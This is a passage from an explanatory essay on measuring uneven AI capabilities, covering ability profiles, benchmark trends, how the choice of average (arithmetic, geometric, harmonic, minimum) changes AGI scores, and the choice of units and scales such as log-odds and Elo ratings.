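*B* differed greatly between scales. It was about 17 for attention and 5.1 for knowledge. By this formula, about one person in 4,900 could manage level 3 in attention, compared with about one in 130 in knowledge. For comprehension, *B* was about 1, so higher-rated questions were no harder for people. A profile that looks even on ADeLe's original scales may therefore be very uneven compared with people. Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI is further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities, once the scales share a human reference.

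The estimates for the world's population came from language models, because nobody has given these tests to a sample of everyone on Earth. Romero and colleagues asked the models to start from a known group's score and adjust for differences in age, schooling and so on. They checked the method by predicting a whole sample's scores from those of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were typically off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that the whole sample scored the same as the subgroup. On an international school test, the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse, since the predictions correlated with the real scores at only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup scores. The world's population also differs from any of these samples far more than a subgroup differs from its own sample.

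### Profiles for jobs

Prunty and colleagues used ADeLe's approach to study which jobs AI suits. They tested six AI systems from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions, rated for eight broad abilities. All six had a similar profile. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects out of sight.

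The six systems' estimated abilities varied much more from one ability to another than their raw scores did. On a scale where each level of demand adds one point, the systems averaged 5.6 for factual memory and 0.3 for keeping track of objects. No question in the set reached level 5, so the 5.6 is an extrapolation beyond what the systems did. Their raw scores were 59% on questions that require factual memory and 46% on those that require tracking objects. Most questions require several abilities at once, so the ability estimates depend on working out which one caused each failure. It was especially hard to separate the three weakest abilities from one another.

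The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities their work needed. Planning came near the top for almost every activity, along with factual memory, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures. Job applicants rarely get credit for being good at planning because employers assume most adults can plan, but employers can't assume that about AI. Prunty and colleagues don't yet have a human profile on the same scale, so their results show where AI is weak relative to its own strengths, but not whether it is better or worse than a typical employee.

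The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compares AI with people more directly but doesn't test models itself. Its experts wrote nine scales, each running from level 1 to level 5, which is roughly full human ability, and judged where AI stood on each. On the manipulation scale, for example, a level-1 robot moves boxes between fixed places, a level-4 robot can unload a dishwasher, and a level-5 robot can help someone get dressed.

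| OECD scale | Level of AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2–3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Manipulation | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |
| Problem solving | 1–3, depending on the system and the aspect |

By these ratings, AI is hardly jagged. One reason is that the scales stop at about human level, so they can show a weakness but not a superhuman strength. A language model that stores far more facts than any person still gets a 3 for knowledge, learning and memory, because it doesn't keep learning from experience. The scales also combine things that AI does well with things it does badly. Chatbots can interpret problems stated in everyday language, which belongs at level 3 for problem solving, but the OECD's experts put the problems they can reliably solve nearer level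 1.

The ratings are also out of date, because they describe systems such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *From PISA to AI*, an article by the team, says they need to reflect the systems of 2025 and promises an update for early 2026. The ratings still affect newer work such as *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which uses the nine scales to estimate how close AI is to the abilities each occupation needs. It finds AI closest to routine office work and furthest from jobs that involve judgement, responsibility and understanding other people.

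### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

Mathematics is probably AI's clearest strength. In 2020, GPT-3 could write fluent text but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. By September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that can take specialists hours. In one contest, teams totalling 40 outstanding maths students and specialists solved 35% of the problems they were given between them, with four and a half hours and internet access. The teams would have done better with more time, but no single mathematician could be expected to match their combined score in that time.

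AI is weaker at complete pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index, one of the tests behind the lab's agentic axis, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A second professional might not match the first on every project either, so human level on this test is probably below 100%.

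Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. The highest composite score therefore did not guarantee adequate work in one small research organisation.

A job can also depend on a step that no benchmark includes. Mollick describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to redo 12 systematic reviews, which combine all the medical studies on a question. The task took two days instead of about 12 years of human work, and the AI made fewer mistakes than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

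Physical work remains difficult for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that robots struggle in unstructured environments, such as ordinary homes, but treats driverless cars as an exception.

Perception has changed most in the past year. ClockBench, a test from September 2025, asks models to read 180 analogue clock faces. At first the best of eleven models read 13.3% of them correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports a median error of three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba ranked first with 39.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 Pro, a version meant for harder problems, only 11.1%, so general capability was a poor predictor of how well a model read clocks.

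The best AI score for reading analogue clocks was 50.6% by April 2026 (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*) and 66.7% in September (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). The gap between people and the best model had shrunk from 76 percentage points to 22 in a year, but the best model still misread about one clock in three.

Models have partly overcome other visual weaknesses. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* tested the leading models of June 2026 on problems that had defeated the best models a year before. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many of them, but Google's Gemini models could not. Even the two best models were only about as good as young children at reasoning about shapes. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% was already above the average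 in the human sample that Morris and colleagues used, though slightly below the 77% average in the lab's sample.

### Is the unevenness shrinking?

The two Gemini models and the clock scores suggest that it is. There is also a reason to expect weaknesses to disappear quickly once they matter. AI companies concentrate on what Mollick calls "reverse salients", borrowing the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the one problem that holds back a whole technology. Solving one makes many tasks possible at once. For example, models could summarise a book well for more than a year before they could make good slides from it, because they had to build each slide out of computer code. When Google released a much better image generator in late 2025, its AI could draw the whole slide as a picture.

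But the record probably exaggerates how much more even AI abilities have become. People write tests like ClockBench because they have noticed that AI fails at something, so the scores start low and have little room to fall. Weaknesses nobody has noticed have no tests, so they don't appear in the record. Tests also can't measure improvement once models reach full marks. A model that already has full marks on a school maths contest scores no higher on it after learning to solve research problems.

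Some newer evidence also points to improvement in particular abilities. In Prunty and colleagues' profiles, the strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.25 in planning actions, far ahead of the other five systems, the best of which scored 2.37. Planning was a common weakness, so this made its profile more even in one respect. But it remained weak at tracking objects and reasoning about how to use them. The other systems were already strong in knowledge and language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly better.

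A firm answer would require the jaggedness index for a broad list of tasks over several generations of models, which nobody has published yet. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to teach itself the abilities it lacks.

Even if jaggedness lasts, people may not stay ahead at anything. Suppose a model's z-scores are −1 for puzzles and +1 for maths, and two years later they are +1 and +3. *J* is 1 both times, but the model has overtaken the average person at puzzles. Mollick discusses a drawing in which the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that if AI improves quickly while human ability stays about the same, even AI's weakest abilities could eventually be above human level.

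Mollick doubts that every weak ability will improve in this way. Language models don't permanently learn from new tasks, and he cites research in which memory hardly improved while reading, maths and reasoning improved rapidly. A new employee who forgot each day's work overnight would struggle in most jobs, however clever she was. If memory doesn't improve while the other abilities keep rising, *J* will grow until those abilities reach the limit *C*.

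## How the choice of average changes the verdict

A model with excellent maths and a poor memory could be close to human level overall or far below it, depending on how someone combines its scores. In an ordinary average, the high maths score can make up for the low memory score. Other averages allow less of this compensation, and taking the lowest score allows none.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

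*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities using a century of factor analysis. Each ability earns up to 10 points, and the AGI score is the total. Because all ten count equally, the total is also the arithmetic mean of the ten scores expressed as percentages.

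| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Maths | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27** | **57** |

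Neither model could store anything new for later, such as a shopping list from an earlier conversation. Both lost points for retrieval because they often made up facts.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website.

### A ceiling on every strength

The ten-point limit matters as much as the equal weights. Like the OECD's scales, it gives no credit for superhuman strengths, so GPT-5's successors can't gain more points for maths. The limit also applies to the parts of each ability. Speed, for example, consists of ten tests worth a point each. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and maths, but this earns it only 3 of the 10 points.

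A total of 100 requires full marks in all ten areas, but below that, strengths in some areas can make up for weaknesses in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

The choice of average affects how to read forecasts of the score. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident. A model that scores above 95 must have more than half marks for every ability, because the other nine can supply at most 90 points. A model with complete amnesia therefore couldn't reach the forecast threshold, but one with just over half marks for memory could.

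ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, has a similar ceiling. It scores an AI by how many actions the AI takes compared with a person. According to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, an AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%, and one that takes fewer actions than a person gets no extra credit. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out.

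By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but the score is capped at 100%, so it doesn't show how many fewer.

### Atari scores without a ceiling

Atari games show what can happen without a limit. For years, researchers tested game-playing AI on 57 games from the Atari 2600, an early home console. They scored the results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The table compares two DeepMind systems, using figures from *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020).

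| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Mean, with each game limited to 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human tester | 51 of 57 | 57 of 57 |

MuZero has the higher mean, but a few games account for much of it. Its scores on *Assault* and *Krull*, each above 25,000%, together added about 900 percentage points to its mean. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get past a series of traps before scoring anything.

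The median is the score on the middle game, so a few enormous scores hardly affect it. But it also doesn't reflect how low the worst scores are, and MuZero still comes out ahead. Agent57 leads only when we cap the score on each game at 100%, or when we count the games on which each system beat the tester.

The tester was also a fairly weak player. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed using human world records instead. Agent57 had beaten the record on 18 of the 57 games, according to Fan's *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). Its mean score was nearly 48 times the tester's and it beat the tester at every game, but it was worse than the best human at about two-thirds of them.

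### Averages that penalise weakness

The arithmetic mean belongs to a family called power means. For *n* positive scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the power mean with exponent *p* is

*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

The lower *p* is, the more a low score pulls down the result.

- When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean.
- As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together.
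- When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, *n*/(1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ). A driver who covers half a journey at 30 km/h and the other half at 60 km/h has an average speed of 40 km/h, the harmonic mean of the two.
- As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, or lowest score. As *p* rises towards infinity, it approaches the maximum.

*VAHBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that make long videos, gives two example sets of scores with the same arithmetic mean. The table adds the harmonic mean and the minimum.

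| | Scores of 60, 60, 60 | Scores of 100, 75, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 33.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 60 | 13.4 |
| Minimum | 60 | 5 |

All four agree about the even set. For the uneven one, the results range from 60 to 5.

Doubling any score has the same effect on the geometric mean, so going from 5 to 10 raises it as much as going from 50 to 100. *VAHBench* uses this mean because, with the minimum, only improvements to the worst score would count.

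The choice of average affects how far a model seems to be from AGI, but not what Hendrycks and colleagues count as AGI, because a model with full marks on every ability scores 100 under every power mean.

### GPT-5 under stricter averages

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied these averages to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because a failure in memory or perception limits what a system can do with its other abilities. His combined measure is the average of the power means for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

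| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| Power mean with *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Combined measure | 7 | 24 |

The total of 58 is one point higher than the current 57. It fits a working memory score of 5 instead of 4, so the calculations below use 5.

Changing the average thus moves GPT-5 from 58% of the way to AGI to 24%, although its abilities are the same. Fourati supports the lower scores by comparing them with results on two hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24 than to 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its combined score of 7.

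This is weak support, because a percentage score on a reasoning test depends on how hard the questions are. GPT-5 could have scored 58% on an easier set of puzzles, and that would not have shown that the arithmetic mean was right.

His argument about memory is stronger, though models can compensate for some weaknesses. A model that stores no new memories can reread a long record of its work, and one that recalls facts poorly can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They say that rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. If so, a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) may make up for a poor memory in an afternoon's work but not in a permanent job. How far an average should let strengths offset weaknesses would then depend on the task.

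### The number that replaces zero

GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, because one of its ten scores is zero and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Fourati gets 16 by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and a different replacement would give a different mean.

| Replacement for zero, as a share of full marks | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 50 |
| One hundredth | 39 |
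| One millionth | 16 |
| One hundred-millionth | 10 |
| One billionth | 8 |
| No replacement | 0 |

With ten scores, each time the replacement for a zero is made ten times smaller, the result falls by about a fifth, however small the replacement already is. Fourati gives the replacement as 0.000001. His main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, so the replacement would be one hundred-millionth of full marks and the result would be 10. His published result of 16 is correct if the scores are fractions from 0 to 1, as they are in his appendix. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, replaces zeros with one billionth.

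Fourati says the number that replaces a zero score can represent the smallest competence the tests could detect. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so the lowest score above zero for any ability is 1 out of 10. On that interpretation, the replacement should be a tenth, and GPT-5's geometric mean would be 50.

The combined measure has the same weakness, because half of it comes from values of *p* below zero, where a tiny score has even more influence. The measure rises from 24 to about 36 when the replacement value is one hundredth.

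Fourati also considers a future model that scores 3 out of 10 for memory storage but otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be 61, only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be 55, up from 16. About 60% of that increase would come from raising the memory score from 0 to 0.1, so the geometric mean can make a barely noticeable improvement in memory look like a large gain in overall capability.

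The result also depends on how the list divides up abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues score storing memories separately from retrieving them, but an older list of human abilities, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), treats "Long-Term Storage and Retrieval" as one ability. If we combine the two, GPT-5 gets 2 out of 10 for memory and has no zeros to replace. The geometric mean of its nine scores is then 55, while the arithmetic mean rises only to 62.

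Dividing abilities further has the opposite effect, because finer divisions are likely to produce more scores of zero. When Fourati recalculated each ability as a weighted geometric mean of its parts, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70% to 19%. Its score for hearing and speech fell from 60% to about 1%, because it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds.

### When the ranking changes too

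A stricter average can also change which of two models ranks higher, even when neither has a score of zero. Fourati's paper lists the scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 versus 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 versus 42.3).

GPT-5.1 scored higher on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. The geometric mean still puts Claude first, mainly because of one test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would lead on both averages. Whether Claude should rank first depends on what the model is for. That score should matter a great deal to someone who wants an assistant to operate a computer, but little to someone who wants help with science questions.

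Gemini 3 Pro's lead doesn't depend on the choice of average. Its arithmetic mean was 71.9, and Fourati found that the model stayed ahead of the other three for every *p* from −1 to 1.

### Averaging narrows the human range

So far, we have used either full marks or a single tester to represent human performance. But people vary, and we have to combine their scores by the same rule we use for a machine's.

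Suppose people take ten tests, their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on each test, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3. The standard deviation of people's averages is then √((1 + 9 × 0.3)/10), or about 0.61, by the formula from the example of a machine with twenty sub-abilities.

A machine with a z-score of 1 on every test beats 84% of people on each one. Its average is also 1, but people's averages vary less than their scores on a single test, with a standard deviation of 0.61 instead of 1. The machine's average is therefore 1/0.61, or about 1.64, standard deviations above the human mean, which is higher than 95% of people's averages. This means a machine can leave the human range on the average sooner than on the separate tests.

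The same thing happens below the human average. The next table is for a machine with a z-score of −1 on all ten tests.

| What we compare | Share of people the machine beats |
|---|---|
| Any one test | 16% |
| Average of the ten tests | 5% |
| Lowest of the ten scores | About 65% |

The machine does well on the last comparison because most people are bad at something. About 65% of people have at least one score below −1, and the machine has none. So its weakest ability is better than most people's weakest ability, even though it does worse than most people on every test.

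A machine with nine scores of +3 and one of −3 gets the opposite verdicts. Its average of 2.4 is almost four standard deviations above the human mean, but its lowest score is worse than the lowest score of about 99 people in 100.

It would therefore be unfair to compare a machine's weakest ability with the human average for that ability, because a typical person would fail such a test too. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their score of 100 describes someone who has mastered all ten abilities, which is a higher standard than a college degree.

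### Which average suits which purpose

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that test results should keep enough detail to support the claims people later base on them, since an average can hide differences that matter. A choice of average is easier to defend when it matches how the separate abilities combine to produce a result.

If the tasks are independent, adding up the scores makes sense. A company that needs translation and bookkeeping can give the translation to a model that is bad at bookkeeping and hire a person for the accounts. The model's weakness at bookkeeping doesn't reduce the value of its translations.

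When a single success is enough, a model's best performance, which the maximum measures, matters most. *On Jaggedness* (2026), an online essay, gives the example of research in which a correct proof solves the problem and people can easily check it. The worst performance matters most when a single failure can do irreversible harm, as in the essay's example of a chatbot that might trigger psychosis in a user.

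Many jobs consist of steps that must all go well. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although thousands of other parts had worked. In a simple version, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step:

*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

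If a job has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that the whole job succeeds is about 60%. If nine steps are certain to succeed and the other has a 50% chance, the job has a 50% chance. Multiplying the chances ranks systems in the same order as their geometric mean, because the geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product. This justifies using the geometric mean for such jobs, as long as the scores are chances of success and the steps fail independently. Hendrycks and colleagues' points for vision or memory are not chances of success.

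Even when every step matters, the AI may not have to do all of them. *On Jaggedness* considers what happens when each step goes to the human or the AI, whichever is better at it. Suppose a job has three steps.

| Who does the work | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 99% | 99% | 50% | 49% |
| Person alone | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| The better one at each step | 99% | 99% | 90% | 88% |

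The AI is a poor replacement for the person but very useful to work with. An AI with a 79% chance at every step would also succeed about 49% of the time on its own, but it wouldn't help the person, who is better at every step. An AI's uneven abilities are an advantage when people can divide the work with it.

Dividing the work is sometimes difficult. If steps 2 and 3 have to stay together, the person should do both, and the chance of success falls from 88% to 80%. Someone also has to know which steps the AI is bad at, and passing work back and forth takes time. *On Jaggedness* points out that companies will have a strong incentive to reorganise jobs to make them easier to divide.

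Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker who hands some steps to a machine has more time for the rest and can do them better. Automating one step therefore changes the value of automating another. They conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, counting the tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

Prunty and colleagues use a weighted geometric mean to match AI systems to work, weighting each ability by how important employees said it was. A severe weakness lowers the score a lot if the ability is important, but only a little if it isn't. The scores help find promising uses for AI, but they don't show whether a system is good enough at each ability to do the job.

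The harmonic mean is often the right average for measuring how quickly work gets done, for the same reason as with the driver's speed. Suppose a project has ten steps that take a day each and must follow one another. If AI makes one step instant, the project takes nine days and goes about 11% faster. If AI makes nine steps instant, the project still takes a day, so it goes ten times faster and can't go any faster unless the remaining step speeds up. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a similar argument that tasks that are slow to improve act as "weak links" and hold back the growth of whole economies.

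The slow step need not involve a weakness in the AI. Mollick's example in One Useful Thing is drug development, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still have to recruit patients and wait for results, and regulators have to review the applications. A higher score for any of the AI's abilities would not shorten those steps.

*On Jaggedness* argues that when a system's abilities are very uneven, judging it by its weakest one is closer to the opposite of cautious, though it might seem cautious to people who worry about AI's dangers. By the time the weakest ability reaches human level, the others will be far beyond that level, and the system could have been powerful enough to do serious harm for years.

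## Diminishing returns at the extremes and the choice of unit

A player who never loses at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) cannot get much better at it, and most children reach that point with a little practice. Other tasks also have a best possible performance. A diagnosis can't be more than correct, and two perfect chess players would probably draw every game. If extra skill stops helping at some point, a machine's largest leads over people should perhaps count for less in an overall comparison than their size suggests.

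### How much room there is above people

A reader called orin made this argument in the Slate Star Codex thread, against the long stretch to the right of Einstein in Yudkowsky's diagram. A graph of progress at noughts and crosses would flatten almost at once. Orin expected the same to happen later in chess and Go, where even a perfect program could not force the best humans into a hopeless position within ten moves. Orin guessed that a machine might cook 10% or 20% better than a person, and added that physical limits restrict how much computer chips can improve.

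*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, develops the idea by comparing tasks. Computers are astronomically better than people at multiplying large numbers. Their lead in chess is smaller. The best program beats the best human nearly every time, but it mostly picks openings that people have played for decades, and according to the essay it would lose to the human champion if it started without its queen. Machines were still behind people at writing novels and large computer programs. The essay suggests that the lead may shrink as tasks become more open-ended, because the number of possibilities grows so fast that each further step in ability is harder than the last. It leaves the question open, and one of its main examples is now out of date, since AI has improved enormously at programming.

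Several readers of Slate Star Codex accepted that ceilings exist but doubted that people are near them. A reader called Linvega wrote that if humans had never evolved, chimps might have taken themselves for the natural limit of intelligence. The fastest animal runs at about 120 km/h, which is slower than Linvega's average speed on a motorway. Another reader, Adrian, wrote that people could be close to perfect at each separate task and still be far from perfect at a system of many connected tasks. No single engineer understands a whole computer from the chip to the applications, so a machine that did could redesign all of it together.

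Go provides some evidence that people can misjudge how far they are from a ceiling. After a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo had won 60 games in a row against top professionals, Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, wrote that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". People had studied the game for thousands of years without realizing how much better it could be played.

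Games also have ceilings because their rules limit what a player can do. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that someone playing chess in real life could also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or swap pieces when nobody is looking. The related page *rich domain* calls an area of activity rich if it has too many possibilities for people to search and nobody can show that a particular outcome is out of reach. Bribing a referee does not make anyone better at chess, so it does not raise the ceiling for chess itself. But most work is like chess in real life because nobody has listed the permitted moves, so the ceilings of games are weak evidence about the ceiling for running a company or developing a drug.

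### One machine in three units

Even where a ceiling exists, the unit affects how much a machine's lead counts. Suppose people are right 95% of the time both in perception and in unusual situations, while a machine is right 99.5% of the time in perception but only 60% in unusual situations.

We can express these results as accuracy or as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of 95% gives odds of 95/5, or 19. We can also use the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, odds of 10 have a log-odds of 1 and odds of 100 have a log-odds of 2.

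| Unit | People, at both | Machine, perception | Machine, unusual situations | Machine, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.5% | 60% | 79.75% |
| Log-odds | 1.28 | 2.30 | 0.18 | 1.24 |
| Odds | 19 | 199 | 1.5 | About 100 |

The machine is far below people by average accuracy, about level with them by average log-odds, and far above them by average odds. These averages match those of a machine that is right 79.75%, 94.5% and 99% of the time, respectively, at both abilities.

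Odds can give contradictory results depending on whether they count right answers per wrong one or wrong answers per right one. Counted the second way, people score 0.05 and the machine averages 0.34, so the machine now looks more than six times worse. Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping right and wrong only changes the sign.

The machine is better at perception and worse in unusual situations whichever unit is used, but the size of its lead relative to its deficit depends on the unit.

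| Unit | Machine's lead in perception | Machine's deficit in unusual situations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 points | 35 points |
| Log-odds | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Odds | 180 | 17.5 |

How much an improvement from 95% to 99.5% is worth, compared with a fall from 95% to 60%, depends on what the successes are for. The test results record only how often people and the machine succeed, so no calculation from them can show which comparison is right.

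The purpose of a measure sometimes settles which unit to use. If every mistake is equally bad, someone who wants few mistakes should average accuracy, weighting each ability by how often it comes up. The machine makes about four times as many mistakes as people when the two kinds of case are equally common, but fewer than people when unusual situations make up less than about 11% of cases. Odds suit someone who runs the machine on one kind of case until it first fails, because the odds of success equal the average number of successes before a failure. Log-odds suit someone for whom each tenfold cut in errors is worth about the same, whether it takes accuracy from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%. But a measure of "overall capability" has no single purpose, so it has no natural unit.

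### Order without distance

The three units illustrate a general problem with measuring capability. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, where the winner may be a second or a minute ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in what is measured, so going from 20°C to 30°C is the same rise in temperature as going from 30°C to 40°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. A temperature of 200 kelvins is twice 100 kelvins, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

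Averaging requires an interval scale. If we know only the order of the scores, we can stretch any part of the scale without contradicting the data, and this can change which of two averages is higher, as it did for the machine above.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better, because the score is a ratio scale for the number of right answers, not for maths ability.

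A difference in scores can show how large a difference in capability is only if the score tracks the skill it is meant to measure almost exactly, and that skill is almost exactly what people care about. A looser match is enough if we only want to rank systems. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed very well, and faster players are better on the whole, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

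The relationship between score and value can also have almost any shape, so returns diminish for some uses of a skill and increase for others. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific discoveries. An autopilot that works 99% of the time may be as useless as one that works half the time, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a per cent. A discovery system could transform science with a success rate of 1%, and further improvements would add comparatively little.

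Lewis thinks people know more than the order. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. But they would struggle to compare the gap between China and Turkey with the one between Turkey and Norway, and such judgements are too coarse to show whether AI progress is speeding up.

### Chess ratings

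Elo ratings come closer to an interval scale than exam marks do. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, whether the weaker player is a beginner or a master. Removing the logarithm from the formula gives a ratio scale, on which a player's strength is proportional to 10^(rating/400) and doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent.

This works because being good at chess is nearly the same as beating other players. Lewis objects that the scale doesn't extend to anything else. A model that beats another on a set of coding problems 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it a thousand times better at programming.

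The distances also depend on the format of the contest. Suppose Alice wins 55% of single rounds against Bob in a game without draws. Her lead is then about 35 Elo points. If they instead play matches of 101 rounds, she wins about 84% of them and her lead is about 290 points, although neither player's skill has changed. Lewis similarly compares tennis with football, where luck gives the weaker side more of a chance.

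Draws also make it hard to measure differences between the strongest chess programs. A draw counts as half a win, so two programs that draw every game get the same rating, even if one is better at chess. The strongest programs make so few serious mistakes that tournament organisers start their games from positions where one side already has an advantage. This separates the programs again, but it tests them in positions that neither would have reached from the normal start.

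The same programs never lose to people, largely because they avoid the clear mistakes that every human sometimes makes. If ability were measured only by the odds of winning over enough games, they would be millions of times better than the world champion. Lewis doubts that a measure of ability should depend almost entirely on avoiding mistakes, even though that decides almost every game.

Go players can also measure a gap in skill by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the contest even. By this measure, the AlphaGo version that won the 60 games was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. A three-stone advantage sounds much less impressive than a record of 60 wins and no losses.

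### The assumed curve behind the ECI

Lewis argues that distances on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which looks like an interval scale, come from an assumption. The ECI uses an S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into capability. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model scoring 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one scoring 50% is level with it, and one scoring 88% is two units above it. The curve's shape therefore makes going from 50% to 88% count as twice the improvement of going from 27% to 50%.

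A different curve would give different distances, and the data provide little reason to prefer one curve over another. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, both versions accounted for between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores.

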